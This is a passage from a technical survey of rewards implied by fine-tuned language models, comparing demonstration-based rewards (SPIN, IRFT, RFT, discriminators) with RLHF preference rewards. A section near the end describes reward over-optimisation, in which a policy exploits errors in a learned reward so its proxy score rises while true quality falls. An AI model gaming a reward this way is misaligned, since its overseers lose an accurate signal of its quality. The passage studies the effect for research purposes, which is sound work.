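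The general form of this ambiguity is potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ of the prefix that is zero at the end of the text, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

When summed over a response, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), so the total reward changes by the same amount for every response to a prompt. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such a change does not alter the optimal policy. Choosing Φ = V turns the implied reward into log π(a | s), so this reward is equally valid for the same behaviour. We cannot tell from demonstrations which of these rewards, if any, the writers had in mind.

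Demonstrations also don't determine the scale of the reward. If writers choose between two sentences 60% and 40% of the time, and their behaviour is optimal with an entropy weight of β, the rewards differ by β log 1.5. This is 0.41 at β = 1 and 4.1 at β = 10. The choices alone can't distinguish a strong preference followed erratically from a weak one followed consistently.

This matters a lot if the reward is supposed to express what the experts wanted, but not if the developer only wants to reproduce the demonstrations. Suppose 90% of experts answer a question with a careful explanation, in one of 100 equally common wordings, and 10% write "I don't know". Each explanation has probability 0.009 and a log-probability of −4.71, compared with −2.30 for "I don't know". The implied reward is therefore higher for "I don't know" than for any of the explanations, even though 90% of experts chose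 to explain.

The SFT model still gives an explanation 90% of the time, because there are 100 explanations. But a system that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest implied reward will usually pick "I don't know". Using token rewards to find the mistake in an answer is also risky, because two equivalent rewards may give different results.

### Autoregressive models as energy-based models

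The implied reward does not depend on anything specific to SFT. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) proves a general equivalence between autoregressive models and energy-based models whose negative energy is a sum of token rewards. The implied-reward formula with γ = 1 matches each set of rewards with exactly one set of logits, and each response then has the same probability under both models.

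In this correspondence, V(s₀) is the logarithm of the energy-based model's normalising constant. In the film example, the exponentials of the four total rewards sum to 3.72, which is exp(1.313). Blondel and colleagues derive the soft Bellman equation from the chain rule of probability alone, without assuming any optimisation.

Every language model is therefore optimal for some reward, as Rafailov and colleagues also point out. This includes a network with random weights and one trained entirely on spam. As with Shi and colleagues' learned reward, the fact that some reward fits the model is not evidence of what the writers were aiming for.

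Computing rewards from logits takes work proportional to the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary, but computing logits from rewards takes far more because it requires summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten positions to fill, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations.

Likelihood training avoids this explicit conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that autoregressive and energy-based models have the same minimum loss, so teacher forcing has no disadvantage if the model can represent any function. They tested this on tiny models, with vocabularies and sequence lengths small enough to compute the normalising constant exactly. The two losses converged to the same minimum and stayed close throughout training, even though the energy-based model used a bidirectional transformer.

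The proof assumes unlimited flexibility and perfect optimisation. A bidirectional network can score a finished response as a whole, but each logit must be computed from the prefix alone and still reflect every possible continuation. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, checking a finished path is easy, but computing the right logits for the first node requires searching for the path. Blondel and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of reaching the optimum, not to the objective. They also bound the KL divergence between the two models by 2T times the largest logit error, where T is the number of tokens. For 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 10 nats, which is too loose to show that the models are close.

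This difference in difficulty is a good reason to use reinforcement learning when the reward comes from a source other than the SFT model. A simple rule can score a finished path, and training then solves the harder problem of learning a policy that plans ahead. But a reward computed from an SFT model's logits contains only the planning that the model already learned during SFT.

### Applying the reward to new prompts

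A reward computed from an SFT model cannot contain information about the writers that the model lacks, but it can score answers to prompts that have no written response. In *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, Hao, Liu and Mou (2022) fine-tuned T5-Base on 60,000 pairs of conversational turns and kept a frozen copy to supply the reward. They then trained the model with REINFORCE, using a million lines from film subtitles as prompts, without the replies.

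Their reward replaces the log-sum-exp with a maximum:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Summed along a response, this gives

max over a of Q(s₀, a) + Σₜ log [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / max over a of π(a | sₜ) ].

Each term in the sum is zero if the token is the SFT model's likeliest and negative otherwise. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy is therefore greedy decoding of the original SFT model. Unlike a plain log-likelihood, this reward does not favour short answers, because adding the likeliest token does not lower the total.

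| Training | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MLE on the conversation pairs | 8.96 | 3.69 |
| Then self-training on the new prompts | 9.10 | 3.73 |
| Then RL with a learned estimate of BLEU | 10.34 | 4.18 |
| Then RL with the implied reward, paid at the end | 9.75 | 3.99 |
| Then RL with the implied reward, paid at every token | 11.02 | 4.30 |

Self-training, in which the model learns from its own replies to the new prompts, barely helped, so the prompts alone do not explain the gain. Giving reward at every token worked better than giving the same total at the end. The objective is identical, so the advantage must come from easier optimisation. The gain was smaller on paraphrasing, where a version of BLEU that penalises copying the input rose from 23.27 to 23.78, compared with 23.44 for self-training.

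Hao and colleagues found that ordinary REINFORCE was unstable and that the model started to generate meaningless sentences. They therefore drew samples from a copy of the policy that they updated only every 5,000 steps. When they updated it every 1,000 steps, BLEU rose quickly and then fell, which they attribute to too little exploration. A run with a constant reward would help show how much the implied reward contributed.

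### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues use the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning, and take the extra information from a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. The reward for a token is

log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s).

The reward measures how much the second half of SFT changed a token's log-probability. If the token's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69. A token with a probability of 0.9 both before and after has a reward of zero. Both terms in the reward are log-probabilities, so the arbitrary constants in the logits have no effect.

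Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset that includes responses written by language models. They then applied REINFORCE, weighting each token by the sum of the rewards from that point on. GPT-4o compared each resulting model's answers with the SFT model's on instructions from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA. The table gives the average win rate, with ties counting as half a win.

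| Model | Reward at every token | Same reward, paid at the end | log π_SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 59.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.8% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3% | 47.9% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.1% | 62.7% | 49.2% |

On the fourth evaluation, MT-Bench, the full method raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. It also beat two other methods that learn only from demonstrations, SPIN and GSIL, in every comparison except Gemma's MT-Bench score, where GSIL scored 0.02 higher.

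The improvement over SFT depends on the checkpoint, which fits the theory. Without the checkpoint, the models did slightly worse than SFT, as the last column of the table shows. Li and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards short answers, since every additional token lowers the total log-probability.

Where does the checkpoint's information come from? It saw only part of the same data, so it adds nothing about the writers, but the difference between the two models shows the direction in which SFT was moving. With a KL penalty of weight β towards the SFT model, the optimum is proportional to

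π_SFT(y | x) · [ π_SFT(y | x) / π_half(y | x) ]^(1/β),

which moves further in that direction. Comparing the method with additional epochs of SFT would show whether reinforcement learning is needed to get this benefit. The choice of checkpoint also matters. One from early in training is a weak baseline, and a late one differs too little from the final model. The halfway point worked best.

Response length is a possible confounder. On the SFT model's own samples, the average reward at each prefix is KL(π_SFT‖π_half), which is never negative, so longer answers tend to receive more total reward at the start of training. GPT-4o may also prefer longer answers, so a comparison at equal length would be more convincing. Sharpening is a less likely explanation, because the method still outperformed SFT at different sampling temperatures on LIMA.

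Li and colleagues also tested a version that put the V terms back into the reward. This lowered the average win rate by 2 to 8 points. In theory, these terms do not change the expected REINFORCE gradient, so they probably made the updates noisier.

The paper gives one example of using token rewards to locate a mistake. The researchers changed the multiplier 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution to a wage problem, and the wrong digit received a low reward. They also prove that an accurate policy implies an accurate reward, but the theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards. Their proof that SFT is a form of IQ-Learn holds only without that penalty, so the theorem does not cover the reward implied by plain SFT.

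### Correlations with task metrics

Wulfmeier and colleagues examined the implied reward without using it to train a second policy. They sampled responses to the prompts in each validation set, added up the token rewards for each response, and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between these totals and the usual metrics. This correlation is 1 if two scores put the responses in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The IQ-Learn models had trained on a mixture in which 10% of the data was their own samples.

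| Task | Metric | IQ-Learn | MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TLDR) | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Reddit summaries (TLDR) | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Translation (WMT22) | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Accuracy | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The GSM8K row gives accuracy when a calculator does the arithmetic. Without one, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.04.

An MLE model's likelihoods may contain information about quality that these correlations don't show. The correlations compare answers to different prompts, so V(s₀) affects the ranking, and MLE leaves V(s₀) arbitrary. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that the values in an MLE model's logits can be "arbitrarily inaccurate". Even if likelihood ranked the answers to each prompt perfectly, a random offset for each prompt could hide this.

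With IQ-Learn's penalty, by contrast, V(s₀) estimates how improbable a typical answer to the prompt is, so the total reward measures whether an answer is more or less likely than usual for that prompt. This alone could produce much of the difference between the two columns. Sampling several answers to each prompt and ranking each prompt's answers separately would remove the offset and make the comparison fairer.

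Wulfmeier and colleagues found consistent correlations across tasks only when they also included the model's own samples. They suggest the samples help the model distinguish poor text from the demonstrations. The loss does this only indirectly, because it pulls the rewards of both kinds of text towards zero but raises the likelihood of only the demonstrations.

The correlation on GSM8K may be low because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the reward sums scores over the whole solution. ROUGE and BLEU measure overlap with a human reference, which is close to what imitation trains for. The implied reward therefore correlates much better with resemblance to the demonstrations than with correctness.

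## Rewards from demonstrations and rewards from preferences

The reward implied by an SFT model measures how closely a response resembles the demonstrations. RLHF fits its reward to people's choices between responses, and those people don't have to be able to write a good response themselves. The two rewards are fitted with almost the same loss function, but they can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

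### Two logistic losses

In RLHF, a judge reads a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the judge prefers a to b with probability

P(a ≻ b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ),

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, the reward model minimises

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

A discriminator learns without a judge. It gives a score s to a reference response y and to a model's response ŷ, and minimises

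−log σ( s(x, y) ) − log( 1 − σ( s(x, ŷ) ) ).

The preference loss and the discriminator loss are both forms of logistic regression. With unlimited data, the difference between two preference rewards equals the log-odds of the judge's choice, while the discriminator's score equals log[ p(y | x) / π(y | x) ]. GAD trains its discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the source of the labels matters more than the formula.

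Suppose that people answering a question make the same mistake 80% of the time, and that a model makes it 20% of the time. Judges who see both answers prefer the correct one 90% of the time.

| Answer | Human writers | Model | Discriminator score | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Correct | 20% | 80% | −1.39 | 2.20 |

The discriminator rewards the mistake because the model makes it less often than people do. This is correct if the goal is to match the data, but it conflicts with the goal of writing good answers. Developers can reduce the conflict by collecting good demonstrations, but it returns once the model writes better answers than its demonstrators.

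Preference rewards depend just as much on the judges. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a Bradley–Terry reward cannot represent some combinations of judges' preferences. Suppose three judges rank responses A, B and C in the orders A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same value, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

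### RLHF as distribution matching

The RLHF objective described earlier is

E over y from π of [ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

and its target distribution, with the normalising constant Z(x) written out, is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β( log π* − log π_ref + log Z ). After substituting this into the objective, the log π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

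β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, so the best policy minimises the reverse KL to π*. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley interpreted this in 2022 as Bayesian inference, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If no available policy equals π*, the optimum is still the available policy with the smallest reverse KL to it.

RLHF therefore also matches a distribution, but the reward and the reference model define the target. Minimizing the reverse KL is practical here, unlike with a corpus, because a developer can compute π* for any response up to the constant Z(x), which does not affect which policy is optimal.

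The same formula applies when the reward is a discriminator's score. If that score is optimal against π_ref and β = 1, the target is π_ref · p/π_ref = p. In the example above, this returns the mistake rate to the human 80%. With the preference reward, the odds of a correct answer become 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. A target based on the data limits a perfectly trained model to the demonstrators' level, but with a target based on preferences the model can exceed that level if the judges recognise better answers.

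### Diversity after RLHF

For two responses a and b, the target and the Bradley–Terry model together give

π*(a)/π*(b) = [ π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ] · [ P(a ≻ b)/P(b ≻ a) ]^(1/β).

If judges are indifferent between *a* and *b*, ideal RLHF leaves their relative frequency unchanged. But a small β turns a slight preference into a large difference in frequency. Suppose the reference model writes *a* and *b* equally often and 55% of judges prefer *a*. The optimal policy then writes *a* 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.2, and 98% at β = 0.05.

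The objective therefore reduces diversity somewhat, even if training works perfectly. Mode-seeking and the sharpening that Choshen and colleagues found can reduce it further during training.

Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF significantly reduced output diversity compared with SFT on several measures, although it generalised better to new inputs. Cao and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning lowers entropy is consistent with this loss of diversity. In 2026, Wiliński and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found limited diversity among them.

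Of the three studies, only Kirk and colleagues' separates the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. Instruction tuning can include both, and Wiliński and colleagues inspected a finished model without comparing it to an earlier version. The evidence for some loss is good, but it does not show how much of the loss in current models comes from preferences.

### SPIN

In 2024, several groups built rewards or contrasts from SFT data alone, hoping to get some of the benefit of RLHF without new judgements. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN. In each iteration, the current model π_t writes a response ŷ to every prompt in the SFT data. The next model π then minimises

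−log σ( λ log[ π(y | x)/π_t(y | x) ] − λ log[ π(ŷ | x)/π_t(ŷ | x) ] ),

where y is the demonstration. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration always treated as the preferred response. The policy's own log-probabilities supply the reward, so SPIN needs no separate reward model.

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. They used 50,000 prompts from UltraChat and tested the models on six benchmarks. The table shows the average score and the scores on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common falsehoods).

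| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |
| SPIN, one iteration | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, four iterations | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| SPIN, four iterations, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 |

SPIN improved the model using data on which further SFT made it worse. Training with DPO afterwards still raised the average score, which suggests that the preference pairs contained something the demonstrations lacked.

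OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues used as demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues describe as human data, so the gains show a 7B model learning from a stronger model. Five of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which provide little information about the quality of generated text and none about its diversity. On MT-Bench, which grades written answers, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10 after three iterations.

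The theory behind SPIN supports less than it may seem to. Chen and colleagues prove that the data distribution is a fixed point, so a model that matches the data has no reason to change. For a sufficiently flexible model, they also show that each iteration's exact optimum is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) [ p(y | x)/π_t(y | x) ]^(1/λ).

At λ = 1, the model reaches p in one iteration. At λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiment's first three iterations, it overshoots. If the data split 60/40 between two responses and the model splits 50/50, the next model splits 98/2, and the one after that gives almost all the probability to the other response. Each update multiplies the error in the log-odds by 1 − 1/λ, which is −9 at λ = 0.1. Exact updates therefore converge only if λ exceeds 0.5.

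The measured gains therefore cannot come from solving each iteration exactly. Chen and colleagues trained for only two epochs per iteration with a low learning rate, which probably kept the model far from the exact solutions. They also raised λ to 5 in the last iteration, and at that value the same calculation gives a stable factor of 0.8.

### Learning a reward and a policy together

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for a reward whose optimal KL-regularised policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. They show that this is equivalent to the game

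max over r, min over π of E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, ŷ) )/β + KL(π‖π_ref) ],

where y is a demonstration and ŷ comes from π. The reward player's update resembles the reward step in Shi and colleagues' maximum-entropy method.

The game's solution can differ from the SFT model. Suppose a reference model gives three responses equal probability and the data contain only the third. Ideal SFT gives the third response all the probability. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, the game's solution gives it e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is 79% when R/β = 2. The limit on the reward leaves some probability on the other two responses, and as R grows the solution approaches the SFT model.

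The version with an explicit reward model is called RFT. Li and colleagues tested it with a 1.4B policy and a 1B reward model on 10,000 responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. RFT beat SFT in both average score and win rate, but the same outside reward model selected the demonstrations and graded the results. Li and colleagues ran only one round to save computation, so they never refitted the reward to the improved policy.

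The cheaper version, IRFT, uses the policy's log-probabilities as the reward. Its gradient for increasing the likelihood is

E over y from the data of [ ∇log π(y | x) ] − E over ŷ from π of [ ∇log π(ŷ | x) ].

The second term in the contrast that Li and colleagues call remarkable is zero, by the identity that justifies REINFORCE's baseline, so only the SFT gradient remains. Swamy and colleagues prove this equivalence to SFT for SPIN with a linear loss and fresh samples.

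In practice, IRFT and SPIN use a logistic loss and train on each batch of samples for many updates. Any improvement over SFT must therefore come from these departures from the ideal gradient or from noise in the samples. The logistic loss puts less weight on pairs that the model already separates well, and training on old samples keeps lowering the probability of responses that the model may no longer write.

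IRFT differs from SPIN mainly in generating new responses more often. Starting from the same 7B model as Chen and colleagues, but with different evaluation settings, IRFT raised the average benchmark score from 59.48 to 61.03 over ten short rounds. SPIN reached 61.02 in two long rounds with the same total number of epochs, and IRFT with sixteen shorter rounds reached only 60.25, so generating responses more often brought no clear benefit. With a 1.4B model, the SFT, SPIN and IRFT scores were all between 37.18 and 37.69.

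In a more encouraging test, Li and colleagues trained models only on the preferred responses from Anthropic's data, then measured the probabilities the models gave to preferred and rejected responses to new prompts. Models trained with SFT gave the rejected responses higher probability, while those trained with RFT and IRFT did the reverse. Training against a model's own output can therefore recover some of the judges' preferences without any comparisons. A control for length would strengthen this result, since longer responses usually have lower total probability.

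### Selecting responses with a demonstration reward

If GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and a much smaller model writes the negative examples, a discriminator can tell them apart by surface cues such as format or word choice. To avoid this, Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, use responses from the SFT model as positive examples and responses from the model before SFT as negative ones. The two models are nearly the same network, so differences between their responses are more likely to reflect what SFT taught.

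The reward is the discriminator's logit. With unlimited data, it equals log π_SFT(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), where π₀ is the model before SFT. A developer can compute this log-ratio directly from the two models, much as *Beyond Imitation* subtracts a halfway checkpoint's log-probability. It would be a useful baseline for testing whether the trained discriminator adds anything.

Sun and van der Schaar tested the reward through best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They used GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness, and had GPT-4 compare the results. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method named.

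| Comparison | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reward against plain SFT | 68 / 15 / 18 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
| Preference reward against plain SFT | 49 / 26 / 25 | 94 / 4 / 2 |
| Demonstration reward against preference reward | 42 / 35 / 23 | 32 / 30 / 38 |

The demonstration reward did better than the preference reward on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. But the demonstration reward had an advantage because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the outcome, while the preference reward came from human choices. The comparison with plain SFT is also unequal because selection uses more computation, making many attempts at each prompt.

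In a separate evaluation with publicly available reward models, the SFT-based discriminator did better than discriminators trained directly on GPT-4's demonstrations, which supports the concern about surface cues. PARED also trains directly on demonstrations, but limits the discriminator to named properties. Wiliński and colleagues found that this discriminator scored a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random GPT-OSS-20B response 83% of the time for adult users and 91% for children. When it chose among 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, its choice beat a random alternative in only 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. Limited variety among the candidates may be partly responsible, but recognising which model wrote a response is also a different task from choosing the best of one model's responses.

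### Why a separate reward model might help

Even the benefit of a preference reward is not obvious. A reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons used to train it, and sampling more text from the policy adds none. DPO trains the policy directly on the same comparisons. In theory, training a reward model first can only lose information.

Swamy and colleagues make this precise. Suppose the reward model must have the form r(x, y) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) for some available policy π. Fitting the reward to comparisons then selects one such π, and reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight 1 returns the same π, for the reason given for implied rewards. The two-stage method and direct maximum likelihood therefore have the same solution. A similar result holds for DPO with a reference model if the optimal policy is among those available.

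Experiments contradict this equivalence. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts using an offline and an online method, both starting from the same SFT model and human comparisons. The offline method applied DPO to those comparisons. In the online method, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results, and the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of preference data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgements.

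Several simple explanations for the gap between online training and offline DPO fit the evidence poorly. Both methods used the same optimiser, and a second epoch of offline DPO did not close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely helped, so the benefit of training online does not seem to come simply from having more samples.

Swamy and colleagues propose that checking a summary is easier than writing one. If the rule behind people's choices is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer comparisons than a policy needs. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The text it samples adds no information about preferences, but the added computation turns the learned rule into a policy.

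Two results fit this account well. Reward models that scored whole responses predicted held-out human choices better than those built from a policy's token probabilities. Reward models much smaller than the policy also selected summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size.

The researchers then removed the supposed source of the online method's advantage, that summaries are easier to check than to write. With two-word summaries, writing is little harder than checking, and the online method gained only about one percentage point. When they judged summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human reference, the online method gained nothing. The model could still improve, since another epoch of offline DPO raised its ROUGE-L score slightly.

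The results of these tests are consistent with the explanation but do not rule out others. Two-word summaries also leave less room for a better response. ROUGE-L depends on a reference that the reward model does not see, so the reward may have been inaccurate. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to falsify their hypothesis.

### Does the argument apply to demonstrations?

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to SFT, and cite SPIN among the evidence. But SPIN and IRFT build their rewards from the policy's token probabilities. By Swamy and colleagues' account, such a reward is as hard to learn as the policy, so learning it first doesn't make the problem easier. The same applies to offline IQ-Learn. The gains from all three methods need another explanation, such as regularisation.

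RFT, Inverse-RLignment, PARED, RARO and RAL use a separate judge of finished responses. Whether that judge is easier to learn than the policy depends on how the demonstrations differ from the model's output. A preference reward can ignore differences that don't matter to people, but an optimal discriminator has to reflect every difference in frequency, including punctuation and favourite phrases. Its score is log p − log π, where p is the data distribution and π is the model's distribution, so adding log π to the score gives log p. Learning the exact score is therefore no simpler, in general, than learning the data distribution.

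A judge can use a shortcut if one simple property accounts for most of the remaining difference. When the references are exact products and the model often multiplies incorrectly, the judge only needs to recognise wrong answers. RAL's success on multiplication fits this description, although its generator could also reason before answering, which SFT on bare answers did not teach. SFT remained well ahead of RAL on chemical formulae.

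A stronger test would repeat Swamy and colleagues' comparison with demonstrations in place of preferences. One model would receive only SFT, and another would receive the same SFT followed by training against a discriminator of whole responses. If their explanation also applies to demonstrations, the discriminator should help when correct answers are easy to check but hard to write, and should not help when checking is as hard as writing.

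### Why a fixed reward goes stale

Any learned reward has errors, and optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose the reference model produces a certain kind of bad response once in a thousand samples, and the reward model scores it 5 points above everything else. A training set may contain too few such responses to correct the error. The optimal policy produces them 13% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.5.

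Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this over-optimisation in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. As training moved a policy away from its starting point, its score from a smaller learned reward model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell. A stronger KL penalty delays the problem but also limits real improvement.

If the discriminator is fixed, then once the policy has removed the differences it learned, further training exaggerates cues that no longer indicate resemblance to the demonstrations. PARED's length experiment illustrated this additional weakness.

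Refitting corrects the reward on the policy's current responses, but the time and expense depend on where the labels come from. A preference model needs fresh judgements, which take time and money to collect. For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, using recent versions of the model to write the responses. AI judges are faster and cheaper, but they introduce their own errors.

Training a discriminator doesn't require a judge, because the developer already knows which responses came from the model. The main burden is computation. On eight A100 GPUs, each later iteration of SPIN took about 1.5 hours to generate responses and 8.6 hours to train. Li and colleagues estimate that RFT takes about twice the training time of SFT, plus generation time, and it must also keep a second model in memory. Refitting PARED's logistic regression takes much less computation, since reinforcement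 learning already produces the responses it needs.

But labels that only record whether an answer came from the demonstrations or the model do not help the model surpass its demonstrators, since even an up-to-date discriminator can penalise better answers for being unusual. To surpass them, the model needs judgements of quality from people, another model or a program that checks the answer.
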